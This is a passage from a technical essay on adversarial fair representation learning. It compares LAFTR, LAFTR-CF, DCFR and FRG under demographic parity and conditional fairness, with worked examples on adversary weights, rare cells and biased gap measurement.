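so the classifier with the largest possible gap is the one whose decisions have the strongest covariance with S. For the imaginary lender, the covariance is 0.08 in absolute value and the variance is 0.25, which gives the familiar 0.32.

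The fairness test then applies this adversary to the reserved people, and FRG returns the encoder only if the upper confidence limit on ΔDP is at most ε. If the encoder fails, FRG does not try another, because an owner who kept testing encoders on the same people would eventually pass an unfair one by chance.

With K groups, the adversary is a K-way classifier, and FRG estimates how often it predicts each group s for people who are in group j. Each of these K² rates gets a confidence interval with error probability δ/K², so the chance that any interval is wrong stays below δ. For each predicted group, FRG subtracts the lowest lower bound from the highest upper bound, and it uses the largest difference as its upper bound on ΔDP.

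For five groups and δ = 0.1, there are 25 intervals, each with a confidence level of 99.6%. The higher confidence level alone makes each interval 75% wider than it would be at 90%, and small groups widen it further. The reserved tenth of the Income training data has about 11,700 people, only about 230 of them widowed. Suppose the encoder hides marital status perfectly, so the adversary can only guess, and it predicts "widowed" for 20% of every group. The interval for widowed people then runs from about 12.5% to 27.5%, so the limit on ΔDP is at least 0.15 even though the true gap is zero. The corresponding margin for the two groups in Adult is about 0.03, although Adult has only a fifth as many people. An adversary whose outputs vary less from person to person would give narrower intervals.

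The result still depends on the adversary, and training it with cross-entropy can again make it underestimate the gap when a group is rare. Suppose Z is a digit that is 1 for 60% of widowed people and 20% of everyone else, so a vendor could produce a gap of 0.40. An adversary trained with ordinary cross-entropy would predict "married" for everyone, and the estimated gap would be 0. Using its probabilities instead of its predictions would raise the estimate only to 0.02.

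### LAFTR with two groups and with five

Luo and colleagues trained each method 20 times per limit, on different random samples, with δ = 0.1. They tuned the baselines on validation data to satisfy the limit where possible and to predict as well as possible within it.

| | Adult | Heritage Health | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41,000 | 55,000 | 195,000 |
| Sensitive attribute | Gender | Gender | Marital status |
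| Groups | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Share of smallest group | 33% | 45% | 2% |
| Limits on ΔDP (ε) | 0.04 to 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.16 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| Numbers in Z | 50 | 50 | 100 |

LAFTR could meet the limits on the validation data but often exceeded them on the test data, even for the task it was tuned on. Luo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. When an owner tries many settings and keeps one that looks fair on the validation data, that result tends to be partly luck. LAFTR exceeded the limits more often when the downstream task was to predict the sensitive attribute itself, especially when the limit was strict. On Heritage Health, LAFTR also exceeded them more often when the task was to predict age, a task not used in training, than when it was to predict the Charlson Index.

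FRG stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs and returned an encoder in at least 90%. Twenty runs are too few to confirm the promised failure rate, since a method that failed 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 20. But they are enough to detect a method that fails often, as LAFTR did.

These failures can also occur with only two groups, as they did on Heritage Health. LAFTR had one of the best trade-offs there between accuracy and ΔDP on the main task, but it consistently broke the limits when the task was to predict gender.

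The comparison also cannot show whether having five groups made the results worse, because Income differs from the other two datasets in size, prediction task, limits and length of Z as well as in number of groups. Two of its groups are also tiny, and five groups of equal size would be much easier to compare. Results for LAFTR with five groups also depend on which loss replaces the original one.

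None of these studies changes only the number of groups when testing LAFTR. Song and colleagues compared their method with LAFTR only on two groups, and Kehrenberg and colleagues did not test LAFTR. Researchers could test this directly by training LAFTR twice on the Income data, once with people divided into married and unmarried and once with all five marital statuses, using the same K-way loss, people and settings. To separate the effect of the number of groups from the effect of their sizes, they would also need a version with groups of equal size.

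### Continuous attributes

Absolute error is meaningful for age and income because they have a natural order, but it still does not protect against every vendor. Suppose a third of applicants are 20 years old, a third are 40 and a third are 60, and Z is a single digit that is 1 for the 40-year-olds and 0 for everyone else. Without Z, an adversary that predicts age does best by always answering 40, with an average error of 13.3 years. Using Z does not reduce that error, because 40 is also a best answer for the group of 20- and 60-year-olds. Yet a vendor could use Z to approve the 40-year-olds and refuse everyone else.

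The usual solution is to divide the attribute into bands. Madras and colleagues split age at 70, whereas Song and colleagues kept nine age values. Wide bands allow unequal treatment within each band, so with a split at 70, a vendor could still treat people aged 30 and 60 differently. Narrow bands contain few people, and a K-way adversary's error is the same whether it predicts 40–49 or 80–89 for someone aged 50.

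Kehrenberg and colleagues measure fairness with the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi maximum correlation, which also suits continuous attributes. It is the highest correlation between any function of one variable and any function of the other. It is 0 only if the variables are independent and 1 if either determines the other. In the example, the ordinary correlation between Z and age is 0, but the maximum correlation is 1, because one can transform age into a variable that is 1 at 40 and 0 otherwise. An adversary for a continuous attribute could train two networks, one to transform Z and one to transform S, so that their outputs correlate as strongly as possible. The encoder would then learn to reduce that correlation. As with LAFTR, the result would be only as reliable as the adversary.

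## Conditioning on a variable other than the label

Madras and colleagues' losses compare men with women either across the whole population or among people with the same label. Comparing them within each occupation requires a different loss. Xu and colleagues wrote one by replacing the label in LAFTR's equalized odds loss with the conditioning variable F. They called it LAFTR-CF and used it as a baseline for their method, DCFR, because no earlier adversarial method handled conditional fairness explicitly. Madras and colleagues never proposed LAFTR-CF, so any flaw in it is a flaw in Xu and colleagues' extension.

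### LAFTR-CF and its missing input

LAFTR-CF takes the adversary's average error in each cell and subtracts all the averages from |F|, the number of values that F can take:

$$L_{Adv}^{CF}(h) = |F| - \sum_{f}\ \sum_{s\in\{0,1\}}\ \frac{1}{n_{s,f}}\sum_{i:\,S_i=s,\,F_i=f}\left|h(Z_i)-s\right|$$

Here n_{s,f} is the number of people in group s with value f. With 14 occupations there are 28 cells. An adversary that is always right scores 14, and one that predicts the same group for everyone scores 0.

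The adversary in this formula receives only Z, although by analogy with LAFTR's equalized odds adversary it should also receive F. Xu and colleagues write that LAFTR-CF and DCFR differ in two ways, the adversary's input and the weights. In their appendix, they report adding |F| input units to DCFR's adversary but describe no such units for the baselines. Their released code would show whether the experiments followed this description.

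Without F, the adversary has to apply one rule to every occupation, so gaps that favor men in some occupations and women in others can cancel, just as they can across labels. The best score it can reach is

$$|F| \times TV(\bar{P}_0, \bar{P}_1), \qquad \bar{P}_s = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_f P_s^f$$

where P with subscript s and superscript f is the distribution of Z in one cell. In effect, the adversary tests for demographic parity in an imaginary population where every occupation is equally common among men and among women. An adversary that received F could reach the sum of the distances within the occupations, which is at least as large.

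This matters less if Z reveals a person's occupation, because the adversary can then get the missing input from Z. But the encoder can lower the adversary's score by removing occupation from Z without reducing the gaps between men and women within each occupation. Suppose Z contains the occupation and one binary digit. In seven occupations, the share of men with a 1 is 20 percentage points higher than the share of women, and in the other seven it is 20 points lower. The best adversary scores 14 × 0.20 = 2.8. If the encoder removes the occupation and keeps the digit, the best score falls to 0. A vendor who approves everyone with a 1 has a ΔCF of 0.20 in both cases.

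### From conditional independence to DCFR

Xu and colleagues derived one loss for the whole dataset from a theorem about conditional independence that Daudin published in 1980. Splitting the data by F and applying a demographic parity method to each part could also avoid the problem, but they reject this because it takes |F| separate models, each of which may overfit to a small part of the data, and because it is impossible when F is continuous.

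According to the theorem, Z and S are independent given F if and only if

$$E\big[u(S)\,\tilde{h}(Z,F)\big] = 0$$

for every function u of S and every function h̃ of Z and F whose average is zero at each value of F. (Both functions must have a finite mean square.) One can think of h̃ as a pattern in Z after subtracting whatever F explains. If S is uncorrelated with every such pattern, then Z reveals nothing about S beyond what F already reveals.

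With two groups, we only need to check that E[S h̃(Z,F)] is zero, rather than check every u. Any function of a binary S is a constant plus a multiple of S, and the constant contributes nothing because h̃ averages zero. With K groups, we need to check K − 1 yes-or-no variables, each marking one group.

The requirement on h̃ is harder to meet in training. An adversary network can output any function h(Z,F), which becomes a suitable h̃ only after its average at each value of F is subtracted. Those averages change whenever the encoder or the adversary changes. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (Pogodin, Deka et al., 2022) explains that re-estimating them on every small batch would take impractically many samples.

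The way out is to do the subtraction on S instead:

$$E\big[S\,(h - E[h \mid F])\big] = E\big[(S - P(S=1 \mid F))\,h\big]$$

The two sides are equal because S can be replaced by its average at each value of F wherever it multiplies something that depends only on F. The right-hand side is the quantity that Xu and colleagues call Q:

$$Q(h) = E\big[(S - P(S=1 \mid F))\,h(Z,F)\big]$$

They print it in a longer but equivalent form, as the difference between one term for women and one for men. P(S=1|F) is the share of women at each value of F, so the owner can calculate it once before training. Pogodin and colleagues use the same trick in a method without an adversary.

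To see how Q works in the loan example with three income levels, suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and an adversary predicts "woman" (h = 1) for every refusal. The residual, S − P(S=1|F), is the part of S that income does not explain.

| Income level | Men | Women | Residual, each man | Residual, each woman | Refused, men | Refused, women | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
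| High | 10 | 60 | −0.86 | 0.14 | 20% | 40% | 0.009 |
| Medium | 30 | 30 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 40% | 60% | 0.015 |
| Low | 60 | 10 | −0.14 | 0.86 | 60% | 80% | 0.009 |

At the high level, for instance, the 24 refused women contribute 24 × 0.14 and the two refused men contribute −2 × 0.86. Dividing the sum by the 200 applicants gives 0.009. Q totals 0.032. It is positive even though the lender refuses half of the men and half of the women, so it detects the unfairness that ΔDP misses. Q is much smaller than ΔCF, which is 0.20.

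Q can also be written as a weighted prediction error:

$$Q(h) = C - E\big[w\,|h(Z,F) - S|\big], \qquad C = E\big[P(S=0 \mid F)\,P(S=1 \mid F)\big]$$

Each person's weight w is the share of the *other* group among people with the same value of F. In an occupation that is 90% male, each woman has a weight of 0.9 and each man a weight of 0.1, so the women together count as much as the men together. This makes DCFR similar to LAFTR. In both, the adversary tries to predict S and its score falls as its absolute error grows, and only the weights and the extra input differ.

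DCFR's regularizer is the highest Q that any adversary with outputs between 0 and 1 can reach. Xu and colleagues define it with an absolute value, |Q(h)|, then show that the absolute value is unnecessary because Q(1 − h) = −Q(h). If an adversary h has a negative Q, the adversary 1 − h has a positive Q of the same size.

When F is continuous, every person may have a different value of it, so LAFTR-CF's cell averages make no sense. DCFR still works in principle, because the owner can estimate P(S=1|F) with a regression, though Xu and colleagues tested it only with categorical F. Ghassemi and colleagues assume that a continuous F has been divided into bands, because they think any method needs several people at each value.

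### What the best adversary scores

At each value of F, women are a share P(S=1|f) of the people and have the residual P(S=0|f). Men are a share P(S=0|f) and have the residual −P(S=1|f). Multiplying each share by its residual gives the same product, so

$$Q(h) = \sum_f P(f)\,P(S=0 \mid f)\,P(S=1 \mid f)\,\Big(E_1^f[h] - E_0^f[h]\Big)$$

where the difference in parentheses is the adversary's average output for women with value f, minus its average output for men with value f. Because the adversary receives F, it can choose the best rule for each value separately. The largest possible difference at f is the total variation distance between the two cells, TV_f. The best score is therefore

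$$Q(h^*) = \sum_f P(f)\,P(S=0 \mid f)\,P(S=1 \mid f)\,TV_f$$

If F is empty, the sum's only term is the total variation distance between men and women multiplied by the product of their shares. This equals LAFTR-DP's best score times a constant, so Xu and colleagues describe their method as the same as LAFTR in this case, after rescaling the loss.

LAFTR-EO and DCFR differ when F is the label. LAFTR-EO gives equal weight to the distance among people who would repay and the distance among people who would default. For the imaginary lender with 100 men and 100 women, DCFR multiplies the first distance by 0.154 and the second by 0.071, so a given distance counts more than twice as much among people who would repay.

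### How much a rare value counts

Suppose an owner has data on 10,000 people, and F has two values. The common value has 4,950 men and 4,950 women, while the rare value has 90 men and 10 women. Each loss multiplies the distance at each value by a different weight:

| | LAFTR-CF | DCFR | ΔCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the common value | 1 | 0.2475 | 0.99 |
| Weight of the rare value | 1 | 0.0009 | 0.01 |
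| Rare value's share of the total | 50% | 0.36% | 1% |

The table assumes that LAFTR-CF's adversary receives F. The rare value applies to 1% of the people. LAFTR-CF gives it 50 times as much influence as it has on ΔCF, and DCFR gives it about a third as much as it has on ΔCF.

These weights can reverse the ranking of two representations. Suppose the first hides sex perfectly at the common value and reveals it completely at the rare one. The second has a distance of 0.05 at the common value and hides sex perfectly at the rare one.

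| Where Z reveals sex | LAFTR-CF score | DCFR score | Largest ΔCF a vendor could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely, at the rare value | 1.00 | 0.0009 | 0.010 |
| Slightly, at the common value | 0.05 | 0.0124 | 0.050 |

By ΔCF, the slight leak at the common value is five times worse than the leak at the rare value. LAFTR-CF penalizes the slight leak one-twentieth as much, so it would push the encoder to fix the leak for the 100 people with the rare value first, even if that meant giving up accuracy on the other 9,900. DCFR ranks the two leaks correctly here but exaggerates the difference between them.

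LAFTR-CF's weights also make training noisy. Each of the ten women with the rare value has 495 times the weight of a person with the common value. Xu and colleagues used batches of 512 people for their largest dataset, and about 60% of such batches would contain none of the ten women. If the weights come from the whole dataset, one of these women would count almost as much as all the people in her batch with the common value combined.

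Xu and colleagues instead explain the difference by saying that LAFTR-CF gives minority groups high weights relative to majority groups with the same F, which may make it unstable, whereas DCFR treats the groups equally. The formulas don't support this. At the rare value, a woman counts nine times as much as a man in both LAFTR-CF (1/10 against 1/90) and DCFR (0.9 against 0.1). The two methods give the same ratio at every value of F. They differ in how much one value of F counts relative to another.

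DCFR's weights do have a statistical justification. In terms of the number of people, the weight at each value is

$$\frac{n_{0,f}\,n_{1,f}}{N\,n_f}$$

where N is the size of the dataset and n_f is the number of people with value f. Apart from the constant N, these are the Mantel–Haenszel weights, which statisticians have long used to pool a difference in rates over several strata. They give more influence to strata where the data measure the difference precisely, and nobody can measure a gap precisely with ten women. This is a reasonable way to estimate a gap that is the same everywhere. An owner who suspects that the gaps differ between occupations, and wants to limit all of them, has less reason to use it.

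### Whether a small DCFR score means small gaps

Ghassemi and colleagues object that minimizing DCFR's score need not make the gaps small. They rewrite the best score as

$$E\Big[\big(P(S=1 \mid Z,F) - P(S=1 \mid F)\big)_+\Big]$$

where the subscript plus sign means that negative values count as zero. This is the average amount by which Z raises the estimated chance that a person is a woman. They call it a proxy for the disparity that the owner cares about. It is zero only when conditional fairness holds, but they argue that a small positive value guarantees little.

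They illustrate this with a simulated lender and no conditioning variable, varying the proportions of men and women. The more unequal the proportions, the larger the gap that goes with a given score. The formula for the best score agrees. With F empty, the gap is the score divided by the product of the two groups' shares, so one multiplies the score by 4 when the groups are equal in size and by about 11 when one of them makes up 10%. (Ghassemi and colleagues say that gap and score coincide for equal groups. Under the definition they print, the score cannot exceed 0.25, so their plot must use another scale.)

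But this is the mildest case of the problem. A dataset's owner knows its proportions of men and women, and they stay fixed during training. When F is empty, the objection concerns only a constant factor, which the owner can cancel by raising the fairness weight.

The objection is much stronger when the proportions differ between values of F, because no single factor can correct for all of them. Suppose two occupations are the same size, but one is 50% women and the other is 2% women.

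| Where Z reveals sex | DCFR score | Largest ΔCF a vendor could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of 0.10 in the balanced occupation | 0.0125 | 0.05 |
| Distance of 0.60 in the male-dominated occupation | 0.0059 | 0.30 |

DCFR penalizes the leak in the male-dominated occupation less than half as much as the leak in the other occupation, although a vendor could use it to produce a ΔCF six times larger. If hiding sex reduces accuracy somewhat in both occupations, DCFR's encoder will tend to reduce the small gap and leave the large one in place. Male-dominated occupations are also where one might most expect women to face discrimination.

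A small score still guarantees something. If m is the smallest product P(S=0|f) P(S=1|f) over all the values of F, then

$$\Delta CF(g) \leq \frac{Q(h^*)}{m} \quad \text{for every } g$$

For the two occupations, m is 0.0196, so a score of 0.0059 guarantees only that ΔCF is at most 0.30, and a vendor can reach that limit with the leak in the male-dominated occupation. For the 10,000 people, m is 0.09, so a score of 0.01 guarantees that ΔCF is at most 0.11. The true limit is 0.046, because the value with few women is also rare and cannot add more than 0.01 to ΔCF. The harm therefore comes from values of F that are both common and lopsided. Ghassemi and colleagues are right that no one factor works for every dataset, but the owner of a given dataset can calculate m to see how bad the problem is.

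Ghassemi and colleagues also claim that DCFR's score depends on which group is coded as 1, and they kept the claim in the version published at the AAAI conference in 2025. The claim is mistaken because swapping the codes turns Q(h) into −Q(h), which equals Q(1 − h). The best adversary under one coding is therefore 1 minus the best adversary under the other, and both have the same score.

A numerical check gives the same answer. Suppose 80% of people are men, F is empty, and Z is 1 for 70% of men and 40% of women. Then 64% of people have Z = 1, and 87.5% of them are men, which is 7.5 percentage points above the overall share. The score with men coded as 1 is 0.64 × 0.075 = 0.048. Among the 36% with Z = 0, one third are women, which is 13.3 points above their overall share. The score with women coded as 1 is 0.36 × 0.133 = 0.048.

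They also criticize DCFR on practical grounds, because its encoder receives S and the owner therefore has to know each new person's sex to encode that person's record. They note that one can leave S out, generally with some loss of performance. The same applies to LAFTR when its encoder receives S.

### Weights that match ΔCF

The owner can get a direct bound on ΔCF by changing the weights once more. The loss below combines Madras and colleagues' proof with the definition of ΔCF. It gives the adversary F as an input and weights each value of F by how common it is:

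$$L(h) = 1 - \sum_f P(f) \sum_{s\in\{0,1\}} \frac{1}{n_{s,f}} \sum_{i:\,S_i=s,\,F_i=f} \left|h(Z_i,F_i) - s\right|$$

An adversary that always predicts the same group scores 0, and one that is always right scores 1.

The proof is the one for equalized odds, with F in place of the label. The adversary outputs g at each value of F where g approves women at least as often as men, and 1 − g at every other value. Its score is then ΔCF(g), and the best adversary scores at least as high, so

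$$L(h^*) = \sum_f P(f)\,TV_f \geq \Delta CF(g) \quad \text{for every } g$$

The proof requires an adversary that switches between g and 1 − g as F changes. LAFTR-CF's adversary cannot do this, so its score does not bound ΔCF, even after rescaling.

The bound also holds for vendors who know F. A vendor that buys encoded records may well know each person's occupation from another source, and could then use the best adversary's rule to decide whom to approve. That vendor's ΔCF would equal the bound, so no tighter bound is possible for such vendors. The equalized odds bound is looser in this respect because no vendor knows the true label in advance.

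The new loss weights each person in proportion to 1 divided by their own group's share of the people with the same value of F, whereas DCFR weights each person by the other group's share. In an occupation that is 2% women, the new loss gives each woman 25 times the weight of a person in a balanced occupation, compared with about twice the weight in DCFR. The new weights grow without limit as a group's share shrinks, while DCFR's never exceed 1, so the guarantee makes training noisier whenever one group is scarce. For a continuous F, the owner could estimate either weight with the same regression.

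Weighting by P(f) is right only if the owner wants to limit ΔCF. Ghassemi and colleagues also consider a measure that gives every value of F equal weight, so that unfairness in a rare occupation matters as much as in a common one. LAFTR-CF's weights suit that measure. If its adversary received F, the adversary's best score divided by |F| would bound the unweighted average of the gaps.

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Ghassemi and colleagues tested an adversary with the P(f) weights, and there seems to be no published test of one. Ghassemi and colleagues use P(f) weights in one of their penalties, but that penalty measures the distances directly, without an adversary.

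The nearest thing to a test is their modified version of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's method, in which the adversary receives the model's output and F and has no special weights. Ghassemi and colleagues are unsure whether this targets conditional fairness, because an adversary can partly predict S from F alone. With a cross-entropy adversary, it does. What the best adversary can learn about S splits into two parts:

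$$I(S;\hat{Y},F) = I(S;F) + I(S;\hat{Y} \mid F)$$

Here I denotes mutual information. I(S;F) depends only on the data, so training can lower the total only by lowering the other term, which is zero exactly when conditional fairness holds.

On three of four datasets, the modified method still had low predictive performance and large conditional gaps. On the fourth, it reduced the gaps slightly but did worse than Ghassemi and colleagues' own methods. Evidently, a loss with the right optimum does not ensure good training, and that would apply to the P(f)-weighted loss too.

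### The squared error used in training

Xu and colleagues did not train DCFR with the absolute error in Q. They found that the sigmoid's small gradients made it hard to optimize, so they squared the error instead:

$$Q'(h) = C - E\big[w\,(h(Z,F) - S)^2\big]$$

They made the same change to the LAFTR baselines, so the LAFTR-CF in their experiments does not use the absolute error in its printed formula either.

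For outputs between 0 and 1, the squared error is never larger than the absolute error, so Q′(h) is never smaller than Q(h). Xu and colleagues correctly conclude that the best Q′ is an upper bound on the best Q. They also conclude that the absolute loss will therefore decrease along with the squared one, but this does not follow, because the bound cannot get close to zero.

Suppose the representation is perfectly fair, so that Z is useless to the adversary. At every value of F, men and women have equal total weight, and the best output under squared error is ½ for everyone. The squared error is then ¼ for each person. Since the weights of men and women together average 2C, the weighted error is C/2, and

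$$Q'(h^*) = C - \frac{C}{2} = \frac{C}{2}$$

For the 10,000 people, C is 0.2484. The squared-error score is 0.124 when Z hides sex perfectly and 0.248 when Z reveals it completely. An owner who read 0.124 as a measure of unfairness would reject a representation that hides sex perfectly.

The constant doesn't harm training, since it doesn't affect the gradients, and the best Q′ falls to C/2 only when the two distributions match at every value of F. The shape of the penalty matters more. Suppose Z is a single digit, and at both values of F it is 1 for 55% of men and 50% of women. Removing this gap would lower the absolute-error score by 0.0124 but the squared-error score by only 0.0003, one-fortieth as much. For a digit that is 1 for 70% of men and 40% of women, the squared-error reduction is about one-seventh of the absolute-error reduction. Squared error therefore penalizes small gaps relatively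 lightly, and an owner who wants to eliminate them needs a larger fairness weight than the absolute-error formula implies.

The owner can measure the remaining unfairness by freezing the encoder, training a new adversary with squared error, rounding its outputs to 0 or 1, and using them to compute the P(f)-weighted score. A perfectly fair representation scores about 0 on a large enough set of new people, and a higher score estimates a ΔCF that a vendor who knows F could produce.

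## What happens as the conditioning variable takes more values

The claim that LAFTR degrades when the conditioning variable has many values comes from one experiment, in which Xu and colleagues compared LAFTR-CF with their own method, DCFR, on three datasets:

| | COMPAS | Dutch census | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Reoffending within two years | Prestigious occupation | Income above $50,000 |
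| Sensitive attribute | Race | Gender | Gender |
| Conditioning variable F | Charge degree | Education level | Occupation |
| Values of F | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| People in the training set | 4,321 | 27,060 | 30,162 |
| People in the test set | 1,851 | 11,595 | 15,060 |
| Hidden units in the adversary | 8 | 20 | 50 |
| Adversary steps per encoder step | 5 | 5 | 10 |

For each method, they varied the fairness weight λ from 0.1 to 20, trained five models at each setting, and averaged the models' test-set accuracy and ΔCF. They then plotted the settings that no other setting beat on both measures.

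On COMPAS, DCFR and LAFTR-CF reached similar levels of fairness, but DCFR had the better trade-off between fairness and accuracy. On the Dutch and Adult data, the two curves were close, but DCFR reached lower values of ΔCF than LAFTR-CF could. The difference was clearest on Adult. Xu and colleagues suggest that a larger number of values exposes a limitation of LAFTR-CF, whose loss was originally for one binary conditioning variable, the label. They conclude that DCFR becomes "much better" as the number of values grows, which is a stronger claim than their description of two close curves that differ mainly at the fairest end.

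The number of values changes only when the dataset changes, so any other difference between the datasets could explain the pattern. Adult and COMPAS have different sensitive attributes and prediction tasks, and Adult has seven times as many training records. Xu and colleagues also gave the adversary more hidden units and more training steps on Adult.

Two other results suggest that something besides the number of values also helps DCFR. DCFR already had the better trade-off on COMPAS, where F has only two values. On Adult, it also did better than LAFTR-EO at equalized odds, where the conditioning variable is the label and again has two values.

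The methods also differ in both the weights and the adversary's input. A direct test would use only the Adult data and merge the 14 occupations into seven groups and then into two. At each level, it would train four adversaries, using each of the two sets of weights with and without F as an input. Xu and colleagues did not run such a test, so the evidence on causes has to come from the losses.

### Rare cells

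LAFTR-CF gives each of Adult's 28 cells the same total weight, however few people are in it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists 48,842 records in Adult, 7% of them with missing entries. Xu and colleagues' training and test sets total 45,222 records, about the number left after removing the incomplete ones. Their training set would average 1,077 people per cell.

The actual cells must be far from equal. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which distributes the data, includes the armed forces and private household service among the 14 occupations, and one sex is likely to be scarce in each. Xu and colleagues do not report how many men and women each occupation has. The table shows how often a random batch of 512 people from their training set would miss a cell entirely, depending on the cell's size:

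| People in the cell | Average number in a batch | Batches with none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 84% |
| 40 | 0.68 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.7 | 18% |
| 500 | 8.5 | 0.02% |

The effect depends on how the code counts the people in a cell, which the paper does not specify. If it counts them over the whole training set, one member of a ten-person cell has about 18% of the total weight in a batch of 512, but most batches contain nobody from that cell. The adversary's score is then correct on average but varies widely from batch to batch.

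If the code instead counts people within each batch, the jumps are smaller but the score is wrong on average. The ten-person cell gets a cell's full weight in the 16% of batches where it appears and none in the rest. If women are this rare in one occupation and men are this rare in another, an adversary can gain by predicting "man" for everyone in the first occupation and "woman" for everyone in the second. LAFTR-CF's adversary can do this only if Z reveals the occupation, so training would push the encoder to hide occupation. Hiding it could reduce accuracy without making the treatment of men and women more equal within any occupation.

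A cell can also be empty in the whole dataset, which leaves ΔCF undefined for that occupation. Suppose the training data include nine soldiers, all of them men. DCFR gives each a weight of zero, the share of women among soldiers. But LAFTR-CF's printed formula gives each a weight of 1/9, so together the nine count as much as all the women in sales. The encoder can then lower the adversary's score by making the soldiers' representations look like those of women in other occupations, which does not improve conditional fairness. An adversary that received F would remove this incentive, because it could predict "man" for every soldier regardless of the representation.

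None of these problems comes from the number of values alone. If every cell has the same number of people, LAFTR-CF gives every person the same weight, and so does DCFR. For N people in 2|F| equal cells, the weights are

$$w_{LAFTR\text{-}CF} = \frac{2|F|}{N}, \qquad w_{DCFR} = \frac{1}{2N}$$

Apart from the adversary's input, the two losses then differ only by a factor of 4|F|. Both treat every occupation alike, as ΔCF does when all the occupations are equally common. This would hold whether there were 14 occupations or 1,400. The problem comes from uneven group sizes, and in practice it tends to grow with the number of values because a variable with many values usually has some rare ones.

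The factor of 4|F| also matters for the experiment. It is 8 for COMPAS, 28 for the Dutch data and 56 for Adult. A smaller λ for LAFTR-CF could cancel it, but Xu and colleagues report one range of λ for all methods. Unless their code rescaled the losses, LAFTR-CF's fairness term was weighted much more heavily than DCFR's at the same λ, and the mismatch was largest on Adult, which has the most values. Even the lowest λ may have been too high for LAFTR-CF to train well on that dataset.

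### Gaps that cancel across more values

Without F as an input, LAFTR-CF's adversary can miss gaps that cancel across occupations. Missing them can do more harm as the conditioning variable takes more values, even when the cells are equal.

Suppose Z is a single digit. In every occupation, the shares of men and women with a 1 differ by 0.20, and a coin flip decides which sex has the larger share. A vendor who approves everyone with a 1 has a ΔCF of 0.20, however many occupations there are. The adversary can detect only the average of the gaps after positive and negative ones have offset each other:

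| Values of F | ΔCF | Average gap the adversary can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.20 | 0.042 |
| 1,400 | 0.20 | 0.004 |

The numbers in the last column shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of values. With 1,400 values, the adversary would detect almost no unfairness in a representation that lets a vendor treat men and women very differently in every occupation.

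Gaps in random directions are the worst realistic case. If men had the larger share in every occupation, the gaps would not cancel and the adversary would detect the full 0.20 regardless of the number of values. Real data probably fall between these two cases. The encoder can also increase this cancellation during training, since creating gaps in opposite directions is one way to lower the adversary's score.

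This possible explanation for LAFTR-CF's result on Adult depends most directly on the number of values. The problem it describes would also be the easiest to fix, because the owner only has to give the adversary F.

### Fitting noise within cells

An adversary that receives F has the opposite weakness. It can learn a different rule for each occupation, including rules that fit only chance differences in the training data.

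Suppose that 28,000 people are divided equally among the cells and that Z is a coin flip, which carries no information about them. With 14 occupations, each cell has 1,000 people, and the shares of men and women with Z = 1 in an occupation will differ by about 0.018 on average by chance. The adversary can learn which sex happens to have more 1s in each occupation, so it scores about 0.018 on the training data when the loss weights each occupation by its size. With 1,400 occupations, each cell has only ten people and the same adversary scores about 0.18, so the loss would penalize the encoder for unfairness that does not exist.

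A longer representation makes this worse. If each person's Z has 20 numbers, as in Madras and colleagues' health encoder, a linear rule can almost always separate any ten men from any ten women. An adversary with a separate rule for each of the 1,400 occupations could therefore identify the sex of all 28,000 people in the training data, even if Z were useless for predicting the sex of new people.

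A single network for all occupations is less flexible than that, but its flexibility also grows with F. On Adult, DCFR's adversary receives 60 numbers for Z and 14 for the occupation, so with 50 hidden units it has about 3,800 weights. The same design with 1,400 occupations would have about 73,000 weights, more than twice the number of people in the example.

An encoder trained against such an adversary changes Z to remove accidental patterns, which can reduce accuracy without making decisions about new people any fairer. LAFTR-CF's adversary is less likely to pick up these patterns because it must use the same rule for every value of the conditioning variable. With very many values, an owner may have to choose between an adversary that misses real gaps and one that detects spurious ones. DCFR did better than LAFTR-CF on Adult, so fourteen values do not seem to be enough for this problem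 to matter much, at least in a dataset that large.

### Measured gaps are too large

The same chance differences affect the final measurement of fairness. ΔCF averages absolute differences, so a chance gap favoring men in one occupation doesn't cancel a chance gap favoring women in another, and even a perfectly fair classifier almost always has a measured ΔCF above zero.

For a fair classifier with a positive rate p and n people in every cell, the measured value is on average about

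$$2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

With a positive rate of 50% and 28,000 people, the error is 0.018 for 14 values and 0.18 for 1,400. Multiplying the number of values by 100 multiplies the error by ten. An owner who compared the two figures might conclude that the classifier was much less fair with 1,400 values, although its decisions had not changed.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this problem in measures of how much a model's performance differs across many groups, such as the gap between the best and worst groups or the average distance from the mean. In simulations with 5,000 people in 5 to 150 equal groups, all six measures they examined were too high on average, and the error increased with the number of groups. Their argument also applies to ΔCF, which was not one of the six. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an absolute value is at least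 as large as the absolute value of the average, so random errors push the result up.

This error probably does not explain why LAFTR-CF did worse on Adult, since it affects both methods and is about as large on the Dutch data. If the cells in Xu and colleagues' test sets were equal in size, and a fair classifier gave positive predictions as often as positive labels occur, its measured ΔCF would be about 0.026 on COMPAS, 0.020 on the Dutch data and 0.021 on Adult. COMPAS has the fewest values but the largest error because its test set is so small. The error does make the fairest ends of the curves hard to interpret, since a difference of 0.01 between two methods could easily be luck. Averaging over five runs does not remove the error when all five are tested on the same people.

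Lum and colleagues recommend a measure whose error is easy to subtract, the variance of performance across the K groups. On average,

$$\text{measured variance} = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

where σₖ² is the sampling variance of the result for group k, meaning how much it would vary between random samples of people. The owner can estimate the last term from the data and subtract it.

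A similar correction works for conditional fairness if the owner squares the gaps instead of taking absolute values. For each value of F, sampling noise raises the squared gap on average by the sum of the sampling variances of the two approval rates, so the owner subtracts an estimate of that sum. In the example with 1,400 values, a fair classifier would have an average squared gap of about 0.05 before the correction and about zero after it. The corrected figure would vary by about 0.002 between samples, so real gaps of 0.20 in every occupation, which would raise it to 0.04, would be easy to detect. Ten people per cell would still be far too few to measure the gap in any one occupation.

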